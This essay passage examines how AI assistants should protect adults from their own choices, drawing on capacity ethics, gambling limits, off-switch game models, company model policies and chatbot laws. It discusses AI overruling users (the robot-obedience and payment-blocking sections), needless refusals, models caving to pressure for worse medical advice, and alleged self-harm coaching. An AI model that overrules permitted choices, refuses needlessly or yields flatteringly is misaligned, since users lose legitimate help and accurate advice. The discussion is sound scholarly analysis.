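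Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the question and found that people mean different things by "risk-sensitive". In 22 of them, including Buchanan and Brock's, a riskier decision requires more *ability*. In another 12, including several by the philosopher Mark Wicclair, it requires only more *evidence* that the patient has the usual ability. The remaining seven accept neither view.

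Suppose a patient understands his illness about as well as most adults would, and a mistake could kill him. Buchanan and Brock might say that this decision requires more than ordinary understanding, so he may fail their test however clearly he shows that he understands as well as most adults. Wicclair would have the doctor make sure that he does understand that well, perhaps by coming back in the morning, and then let him decide. The two approaches therefore differ for this patient, though some of the writers Berens and Kim reviewed doubt that they differ in practice.

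The riskier a choice is, the more evidence there should be that the person can decide for themselves, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *H* be the harm of letting someone go ahead who can't really decide, and *W* the wrong of overruling someone who can. Letting the person go ahead is better if the probability that they can decide is above *H*/(*H* + *W*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability must be above 50%. If *H* is nine times *W*, it must be above 90%. An assistant might therefore move $20 when Alice asks, but before emptying her savings account it might ask her to say in her own words where the money is going.

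Wicclair objects that requiring more ability for riskier decisions makes the promise never to overrule a competent patient empty. A doctor who dislikes a decision can call it risky, require more ability and find the patient incompetent. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study based on interviews with psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder whom one assessor judged unable to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist judged that she could decide. Other support may also have helped her, but it is uncomfortable that new facts about the food could change a judgment of her ability to decide.

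Requiring more evidence instead of more ability only partly answers the objection, because somebody still has to estimate *H*. A doctor who thinks an early death is always a disaster will demand near certainty from the dialysis patient who would rather die, and the patient may never be able to provide it. It would help to base *H* on how hard the outcome is to reverse rather than on how foolish the choice seems, because people with different values can often agree on how reversible an outcome is.

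Defenders of the scale reply that a fixed bar could be worse, because if it were high enough for heart surgery, many people would fail it when choosing between two similar antibiotics. They can also accept a limit on how high the bar may go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely agreed that any account of capacity must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time.

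Critics also find it odd that a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh answers in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that the risk depends on the choice the patient faces, whichever option he prefers. If he isn't able to choose between surgery and no surgery, he isn't competent to accept surgery or to refuse it.

Den Hartogh's answer suggests a good check on an AI assistant. If the assistant recommends an investment and Alice agrees at once, it should test her understanding as carefully as it would if she had refused. If it questions her only when she disagrees, it is probably judging her choices rather than her ability to make them.

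### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

A rule can avoid judging anyone's ability by letting people tighten their own limits immediately but making them wait to loosen them. Online gambling already works this way in several countries. In Great Britain, a lower deposit limit takes effect immediately, but a customer who wants to raise her limit has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the change. In Australia the wait is seven days.

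The rule treats requests to raise and lower a limit differently because a limit that is too high can do much more harm than one that is too low. A customer who sets her limit too low misses a few bets, but one who raises it while trying to win back her losses can lose a month's wages before she calms down. The rule also barely inconveniences people who are thinking clearly, since they will usually still want the higher limit tomorrow, so it fits asymmetric paternalism.

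*Self-exclusion* is a stricter version, in which gamblers ban themselves. Through GAMSTOP, a free British service, a person can block herself from all licensed gambling sites for six months, a year or five years, and she can't end the ban early.

The evidence that deposit limits reduce gambling is mixed. Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned more than 4,000 new customers of an online gambling site in Finland to see either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. Over 90 days, the customers who saw the prompt lost about as much money as the others. They could choose any limit, and a limit far above what someone would have spent anyway doesn't reduce their spending. In a British trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, customers chose much lower limits when the menu stopped suggesting very high ones. So the limits a site suggests may matter more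 than whether people have a limit.

In a French study by Servane Caillon and colleagues (2019), half of 60 at-risk online gamblers excluded themselves from gambling sites for a week. Two weeks later there was no clear effect on their gambling, though after two months they reported less desire to gamble. Such a small study of a one-week ban provides little evidence about a five-year ban. People can also get around longer bans. In a Swedish survey by Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff (2020), 38% of people who had used the national self-exclusion service said they had gambled anyway, often on foreign sites that the ban didn't cover.

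None of these studies isolates the effect of the waiting period. The best evidence that a short delay can matter comes from handguns, a very different purchase. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared American states before and after they changed their gun laws, and estimated that making buyers wait a few days reduces gun suicides by 7–11%. The estimate varied somewhat with the method, but it is plausible because many suicidal crises pass quickly.

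A delay before an action seems to work better than a right to undo it later. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses whose customers had a right to cancel within a few days, and they reported that hardly anyone used it. By then the customer already has the product, and to cancel she would have to admit that she made a mistake. To protect a user from a rash purchase, an assistant should probably hold the order overnight rather than only remind her of the returns policy, provided she has agreed to such delays.

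The timing rule works only where the stricter setting is close to harmless. Being unable to bet for a day harms almost nobody, but the woman who told her assistant to limit her to 800 calories could be seriously harmed. For food, medicine or contact with friends, the assistant should make the user wait before it applies a drastic restriction, and lift the restriction as soon as the user asks. Even with gambling, a five-year ban is a big commitment to make in one unhappy evening. It would be better to start the ban immediately and ask a few days later whether the user still wants all five years.

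### When asking is worse than acting

All these rules leave the final decision to the person in most cases. Computer scientists have worked out when that is best for her, using a model they originally built to study whether an AI would let people switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person approve or stop it. The paper proves that if the person always makes the right choice, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. Stopping the robot never makes the outcome worse, because the person stops it only when it was about to do harm.

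To see what happens when people make mistakes, suppose Alice is about to send a large payment and her assistant suspects fraud. If the assistant blocks the payment, she gains 10 points if it is fraud and loses 10 if it is her rent. This simplified version of the model gives the following average results.

| What the assistant does | It is 60% sure of fraud | It is 95% sure of fraud |
|---|---|---|
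| Leaves the payment alone | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks it | 2 | 9 |
| Asks Alice, who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Asks Alice, who is wrong one time in ten | 5 | 8.5 |
| Asks Alice, who is wrong half the time | 1 | 4.5 |

The assistant should ask the user, rather than block her choice, if she would make fewer mistakes than it would make by blocking. When it is 60% sure that blocking is right, it should ask if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. When it is 95% sure, it should ask only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

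Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula, in which a person's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The gain from asking, Δ, is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *σ*² measures how uncertain the AI is about the value of the action, and E[*π*′] is how strongly the person's approval tends to rise as the action gets better for her. The last term is the size of the AI's best guess at that value, |*μ*|, times the chance that she overrules it. The AI therefore gains least by asking when it has little uncertainty and a low estimate of the person's judgement. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

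Most adults are unlike the toddler, but fraud can put an intelligent adult in a similar position. A good fraudster persuades Alice that the payment is safe, so she says it is safe whether it is fraud or rent. Asking her then has the same result as letting the payment through, and blocking it does better on average. Her answer is useful only if it depends on the facts, so a clever person who has been deceived may be a worse judge than a careless one who hasn't.

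Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI becomes less useful if it is made to doubt itself so much that it always asks, and that this loss grows with the number of options it has. Their model also assumes that asking places no burden on people. In practice, each question takes time, and people who get too many stop reading them, as the testers of Claude Code seem to have done.

An AI may have reasons not to ask a person, even one who never makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new system, and the AI knows whether its code suits the old system or the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one, which loses 5 points, while code for the old system fails on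 the new one, which loses 1. Matching code scores 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new.

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only if she has the new system, which earns them 1 point on average. They average 1.75 points if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, because only the AI can tell which mistakes would be minor. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make it best for the AI to ask less often.

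But they prove that if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision, as long as she is rational. An assistant can usually do this, or come close. For example, it can tell Alice that someone opened the receiving account yesterday and that three other customers have reported it. Knowing more than she does is usually a reason for an assistant to tell her what it knows before it considers overruling her.

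### When the AI has the wrong picture of the person

In the off-switch game, the AI is uncertain only about how good the action is, and it knows how often the person errs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn what a person wants from her orders and decide each time whether to obey. If her orders sometimes don't serve her own preferences, a robot that acts on what it infers she wants does better on average than one that always obeys. The worse her orders are, the more the robot can gain in the long run by not always obeying, but the more slowly it learns her preferences.

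This argument for an assistant that overrules people assumes that the robot has a correct list of the kinds of thing the person might care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the list was wrong. Adding irrelevant things to it did little damage and made the robot more obedient than it needed to be. If the list left out something that mattered, the robot obeyed too little, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed.

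For example, suppose that of three restaurants, the cheapest is also the nearest and the most expensive is also the farthest away. Alice chooses the middle one because her sister works there. If she wanted a cheap meal nearby, she would choose the cheapest, and if she somehow liked paying and travelling more, she would choose the most expensive. No way of weighing price against distance makes the middle one best, so an assistant that knows only about price and distance has to conclude that she made a mistake. It will keep "correcting" her, with the most confidence in the cases where it knows the least about her reasons.

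Mill's worry about outsiders applies here too, and a longer record of her purchases may not resolve it, because restaurant bills contain no information about her sister.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice that its list of what a person cares about is incomplete. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same thing if that order were all it knew about the person. If its list is right, the two should nearly always match. If they often don't, the list is missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should for now "err on the side of obedience".

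The advice from both models is sensible, though it has limits. The simulations treat people's mistakes as random slips, but real cravings and habits aren't random. Both models also assume that what a person wants stays fixed, so they are no help when the assistant is changing what she wants. Requiring that a measure be unambiguously desirable to every self she might become would cover that case, but this requirement often permits nothing. Both models also count only how well things turn out for the person. By that standard, an assistant that secretly blocks Alice's payment does nothing wrong if the block is good for her. Anyone who thinks she has a right to decide for herself will want stronger limits on the assistant than the models provide.

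### Letting adults choose their own level

An assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by letting each adult choose how much protection she wants. She might ask for warnings about money, a waiting period for gambling and no comments about food. The restrictions would then apply mostly to people who asked for them, and a level of protection she chose herself is consistent with her right to decide.

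This won't reach everyone who needs it. The least experienced payday borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, so they might not have asked for protection. Others will choose carelessly, like the gym members who took contracts to exercise less. Most people will probably never open the settings, so they will get the default level of protection.

Judging by the false-alarm calculation, the default should be limited to measures that barely inconvenience a wrongly suspected adult, such as information, warnings and offers of help, and people should be able to opt into stronger ones. Refusing by default is justified only if the harm is severe and irreversible or the detector raises very few false alarms. It should also be easy to turn off offers of help on a particular topic. A novelist researching debt doesn't need repeated helpline referrals, and if she is in trouble herself,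 a day's wait before the change takes effect gives her some protection.

Someone still has to set that default, and anyone who might do it has their own interests. A company may choose a strict default to avoid lawsuits or a lax one to keep users spending, which is the profit term in Camerer's inequality. A regulator has less to gain from users' mistakes, but it will hear more about one death that a warning might have prevented than about many pointless refusals. It would be fairer to ask a random sample of users to choose a level after a month's use, when they know what the warnings are like, and make the most common choice the default. Whoever sets the default should also publish how often it stops people who turn out not to have needed protection.

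Who can change the level later matters as much. If Alice's husband or insurer can raise her level, they can use it to control her, so only Alice or someone she has named should be able to change it. The assistant shouldn't try to talk her into a different level, particularly if its maker earns more when she picks a lower one. The company will sometimes need to change what a level does. If an update makes her assistant stricter about alcohol, the assistant should tell her before her next order and let her restore the old level without a wait, since she never chose the new one.

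## How present AI systems and laws protect adults

How much an AI assistant protects adults by default depends mostly on a document its developer has written. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both companies publish these documents and try to train their models to follow them. Governments also set limits, though most of their rules for chatbots are very new.

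### The Model Spec and the constitution

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It is based on five values, including human agency, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the company's reason for the second warning, that such a model substitutes its own judgement for the person's, "risking paternalism or worse". Shiffrin objects to paternalism on almost the same grounds.

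If Alice dictates an angry email, the model may suggest that she will regret sending it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. It may also use what it knows about her, within limits. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants to compare job offers and has previously said that she values predictable hours. The model can take this preference into account if it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it.

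The Spec includes a case much like Alice's. A user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask one question and place the order if she confirms the exception. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because her rule was about impulse orders. It also doesn't need to ask if she says she wants the cake despite her earlier instruction, because she has already confirmed the exception.

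This is sensible for a user who never said how strictly she wanted to be held to her own rule. But thezvi thinks people should be able to set stricter rules for themselves, such as one that takes considerable effort to undo. OpenAI's principle that a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person seems to rule this out. A user who wants a rule to last until noon the next day would need an exception to that principle.

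Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should care about people's long-term well-being and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their well-being against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
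| May the model help with a legal risk to the user alone? | Usually. It should point out what she may have overlooked and then respect her decision. | Usually. It should weigh her welfare but lean towards her autonomy. |
| How does her long-term good count? | The model may raise it but may not decide on her behalf. | The model gives it weight alongside what she wants now. |
| When is reliance on the model a problem? | When it isolates her or makes her emotionally dependent. | When she wouldn't endorse it on reflection. |
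| When may the model depart from her request? | When a rule with more authority than she has requires it. | When a fixed rule requires it, or when Claude judges that the harm outweighs the benefit. |

The entries on reliance show that Anthropic and OpenAI disagree. Anthropic's test is a form of idealised preference, based on what the user would want on reflection. A programmer who asks for working code probably doesn't mind relying on Claude for it, but someone who has said she wants to learn to program might. OpenAI added its rule against encouraging isolation and emotional reliance in October 2025 and gave it the highest level of authority, so users couldn't switch it off. If a lonely man has thought it over and wants a chatbot to be his main companion, his reliance might pass Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's rule would still apply.

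The last row matters most in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy as a reason not to let models judge for themselves which instructions are good for society. Rules with a fixed order of authority let Alice find out in advance what she can't change. Claude has more room to treat an experienced climber differently from someone in despair who asks about the same cliff, but both will find it harder to predict what Claude will do.

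Companies also have their own reasons to refuse requests. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed three goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A refusal that serves only the third goal isn't paternalistic, but users can rarely tell which goal a refusal serves.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". He acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without them.

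OpenAI banned erotica in late 2021. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, traces the ban partly to a text game that ran on an early OpenAI model and sometimes led players into violent sexual scenes they hadn't asked for. Respect for adults' choices is a reason to allow the scenes they request, but not those a model adds unasked.

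In January 2026 OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access. One adviser cited users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Some staff supported the plan and compared the ban on explicit content to past bans on LGBT content. Altman had also suggested that allowing explicit content would increase growth and revenue, so the company had a commercial motive as well as respect for adults.

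The adult mode also depended on telling adults from children. At one point OpenAI's age-prediction system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would give about 12 million of them access. A stricter system would admit fewer children but treat more adults as children until they proved their age. OpenAI said its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

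In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of erotic content in ChatGPT, saying it had other priorities. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors opposed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that there was no launch date.

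Age prediction has remained a problem. For an October 2026 report, the American non-profit Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults, with hints that the user was a teenager. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that testers even said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but did not switch the accounts to its teen version. The testing lasted only a week, and the system might have reacted later, but a 13-year-old would still have had a week of access to the adult version.

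The advisers' two worries need different responses. Keeping children out protects others, and a reliable identity check would largely achieve it, though adults would lose some privacy. An identity check would not address the paternalistic worry that adults will become dependent. OpenAI could address that with research, as it says it intends to, or with limits that adults set for themselves.

### Adults in distress

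The case for stronger protection is clearest for people who may be about to hurt themselves. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. Their rarity also makes it hard to intervene without bothering many people who are fine, as the false-alarm calculation showed.

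OpenAI mainly refers people to crisis lines, suggests breaks, passes some sensitive conversations to a different model and changes how its models respond. More than 170 clinicians helped with the changes. In OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about self-harm, its updated model responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. But clinicians who judged the same response agreed only 71–77% of the time, so even a perfect score would mean meeting a standard that experts partly dispute.

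In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic reported that its newest models at the time responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages that showed clear risk, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. Appropriate responses were less common in longer conversations, at 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

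These tests measure what the AI writes, not whether anyone is better off. Some evidence on that comes from a 2019 randomised trial by Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock with Koko, an online peer-support service. When software detected that a user was in crisis, the service offered a referral, but only 22% said they were very likely to use it. Many said they just wanted to chat. Half the users also had a short exchange about what might stop them from seeking help. Among those who replied to a follow-up a few hours later, this group was 23% more likely to have used a crisis service.

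Fewer than half replied, and using a service doesn't mean that someone recovered. Still, the trial suggests that a helpline number under an answer helps less than its designers may hope, and that an assistant could help more by asking what makes it hard to call.

ChatGPT also lets adults name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if its software and then a human reviewer conclude that the user could be in serious danger. Alerting someone else is among the most intrusive steps an assistant can take, but the user has chosen the person in advance, as in a psychiatric self-binding directive. The reviewer, however, is a stranger who may read part of a very private conversation. Users who fear an alert may also stop telling the assistant how they feel. A trial comparing people with and without a trusted contact would help show how often this happens.

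### What tests of assistants find

AI companies publish policies describing how they want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect its new Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against such policies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI's models did relatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals. Those models are now old, but other researchers have since run more detailed tests.

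*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. It tests six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning, keeping social boundaries, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. The researchers used AI to write 3,000 test requests and another AI to score 25 models' answers out of ten, with set deductions for particular faults. Overall support for agency was low to moderate.

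Those last two behaviours matter most for paternalism. In one set of tests, the user cares more about something eccentric, such as palindromes, than about money, and the assistant scores well if it helps her pursue what she cares about. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on these tests, because they tended to steer people towards the conventional benefit. In another set, the user begs the assistant to make a major decision for her, such as whether to quit her job, and promises to follow its answer. The assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to her.

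An assistant may not always support a user's agency by refusing to decide for her. A woman who has thought about her job for a year and wants a blunt verdict may feel patronised when the assistant declines to give one. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what agency requires, and discourage treating the scores as a ranking.

In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly AI assistants hold to good advice when users resist it. They wrote 450 medical cases about older adults, children and animals, based on clinical guidelines. In each, a caregiver asked an AI for advice, sometimes neutrally and sometimes while requesting a worse treatment. The conversation continued for up to five exchanges, and an AI judge looked for the first inappropriate recommendation.

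When asked neutrally, five of the six main models gave appropriate advice at first in at least 88% of cases. The share of these cases in which the models later gave inappropriate advice was 10 to 51 percentage points higher when the caregiver wanted the worse treatment than in neutral conversations of the same length. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to the caregiver immediately in 7% of cases, after one more message in 42%, and by the fifth exchange in 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave in in 34% of cases, and in 65% when the caregiver also stressed how hard the better care would be to manage.

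Caregivers ask on behalf of someone else, so these cases mostly involve harm to others. But Mishra and colleagues also compared 112 cases in which an older patient or the patient's adult child asked for the same worse treatment. The request had about the same effect on the models whoever made it. That is a mistake, because a competent patient has a right to refuse the better treatment and the adult child doesn't. The models often advised the adult child without asking what the patient wanted.

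The results are harder to interpret from the patient's point of view. A model that explains why one treatment is better and then helps her with the one she prefers may be respecting her choice, but the judge could still mark its plan as inappropriate. How quickly the models gave way is more worrying. If Alice gets a different answer just by repeating herself, she may think the medical case has changed when it hasn't.

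Tests of needless refusal have mostly looked at simpler cases than that of an adult who understands a risk and wants to take it. XSTest, a common one, contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *SIGMA* reports that an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, wrongly refused only 1.2% of these questions, but we can infer little from this about how it treats adults who knowingly take risks.

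Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) studied how three chatbots answered 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots didn't reliably distinguish between the levels of risk in between. Google's Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer, so it could turn away a student who wanted ordinary statistics. All three have changed since, but an assistant can match its protection to the risk only if it can tell intermediate risk from high or low risk.

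### Settings that people can change

An assistant that can't judge the right level of protection could let people choose it. Anthropic's constitution already lets users ask Claude to swear, give harsh feedback or, if there are no signs of danger, stop suggesting professional help when they talk about their troubles. Claude should examine requests to loosen its defaults more closely than requests to be more careful, much as gambling sites make customers wait to raise a limit but not to lower one.

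Researchers have gone further. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Jingyu Zhang, Ahmed Elgohary and colleagues trained a model to follow a plain-language description of what it may produce. A film studio, for instance, could allow violent scenes that a school would forbid, without anyone retraining the model. To score it, they rate how helpful each answer is, *h*, and multiply by *s*, which is 1 if the description allows the answer and −1 if it doesn't:

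score = average of *h* × *s*

A useless refusal has an *h* of 0, so it earns nothing. A model therefore can't do well by always refusing or always helping.

The method mainly gives control to whoever deploys the model. A company that writes the description for its customers may write it to serve its own interests, and Alice might never see it. She would gain more from a version she could read and edit, subject to any minimum the company sets. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that some people should be able to have a system that follows instructions without judging them, while others choose one that supports their long-term development.

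An assistant can also adapt without a setting if it knows enough about the user. Yuchen Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested six models on 14,000 scenarios and found that information about the user's situation raised safety scores by 43%. For example, advice to quit a stressful job might suit someone with savings but not someone who has just lost her home. However, this approach protects people best when they disclose the most, so an adult who would rather not discuss her finances may prefer the setting.

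### Four legal approaches

Britain, the European Union, California and China have all made rules that bear on these questions, and they give the adult very different roles.

| Law | What it requires for adults | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | The largest platforms must offer controls over some kinds of legal but harmful content. | The user |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Nobody may sell or use AI that seriously harms people by manipulating them or exploiting certain vulnerabilities. | The law, whatever the user agrees to |
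| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots must not pass as human, and their operators need a plan for users at risk of suicide. | The operator, above a legal minimum |
| China's rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must guard against emotional dependence and respond to users in danger. | The provider and the state |

The British approach is the least paternalistic. An early version of the bill would have made platforms deal with material that is legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped this in 2022 after critics said it threatened free speech, and replaced it with controls that adults can use or ignore. The controls cover content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and some kinds of abuse. They must either make people less likely to see this content or warn them about it. Platforms have to ask adults early on whether they want the controls.

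These controls were written with social media in mind. They apply only to services that the regulator, Ofcom, puts on a register. Ofcom hadn't published the register by the end of 2025. It has said that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other on the service or if it searches several websites. The Act may therefore not cover private conversations with an AI companion, where an adult might most want such controls.

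The EU's ban on manipulative and exploitative AI, which has applied since February 2025, protects people from the AI but doesn't require assistants to protect them from their own choices. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide differently and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

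These conditions make the ban hard to apply. The assistant that soothed Alice arguably manipulated her, but a regulator would have to show that it impaired her judgement, that it was likely to lead to her eating burgers for years, and that this was a significant harm. Loneliness counts as a vulnerability only if it comes from one of the situations listed in the ban. The ban fits a chatbot that frightens a man with dementia into handing over his savings much better than one that makes someone slightly more dependent each week.

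California's law, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and to publish a plan for dealing with suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. Children get further protections, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

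From July 2027 operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report how many of those users were in no danger. An operator can be sued for having no plan but is unlikely to be sued for a needless referral, so the law gives it more reason to refer too many people than too few. Needless referrals do little harm if the chatbot only adds a line of text, but they do more if it ends the conversation.

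China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft told providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in if they found extreme distress or addiction. Providers would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user said they intended to kill themselves, a person would take over the conversation and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also banned emotional manipulation and required an easy way to leave.

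The ban on manipulation and the easy exit protect an adult's freedom as well as his welfare. Monitoring is different because an adult who is merely sad or spends his evenings with a chatbot has to accept that the company is assessing him. A republican would object to this even if the company never acted on what it found. But monitoring is also the only one of the four approaches that tries to deal directly with dependence in adults, while the others mostly leave it to the adults or the companies.

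### Too little protection and too much

Critics who want more protection for adults can point to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It has tighter limits on topics like eating disorders and dangerous activities, and it is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this amounts to an admission that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and leaves adults with the harmful one because it is profitable.

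OpenAI could reply that adults may want to discuss dangerous activities such as mountaineering, and have a right to. That is a good reason to allow those discussions, but not to let a chatbot feign affection. A chatbot that implies it loves its user can mislead a 40-year-old as easily as a 16-year-old, and telling him the truth takes no choice away from him. OpenAI could let adults opt in to most of the other teen protections.

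In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states made a more serious accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, and that its agreeable manner wins people's trust and reinforces their delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, respect for autonomy is no defence, because the chatbot would have helped to create the wishes it was serving. The study of disempowering conversations makes the claims more plausible, since it found that users often approved of answers that misled them.

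The best argument against the present level of protection concerns privacy more than refusals. To find the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, a company's software has to scan everyone's conversations. Many people tell a chatbot about grief, sex or debt because nobody is watching, and some of them would otherwise tell no one. If this protection makes them stop talking, they may be worse off, and a count of people helped won't show it.

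Adults have also complained about safeguards they never chose. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some emotional conversations from the model a user had picked to another one. Many paying customers objected that the company was treating them like children, and that they had to ask ChatGPT to find out about a switch. OpenAI could easily have announced each switch. It could also have let customers refuse, except when there were signs of immediate danger.
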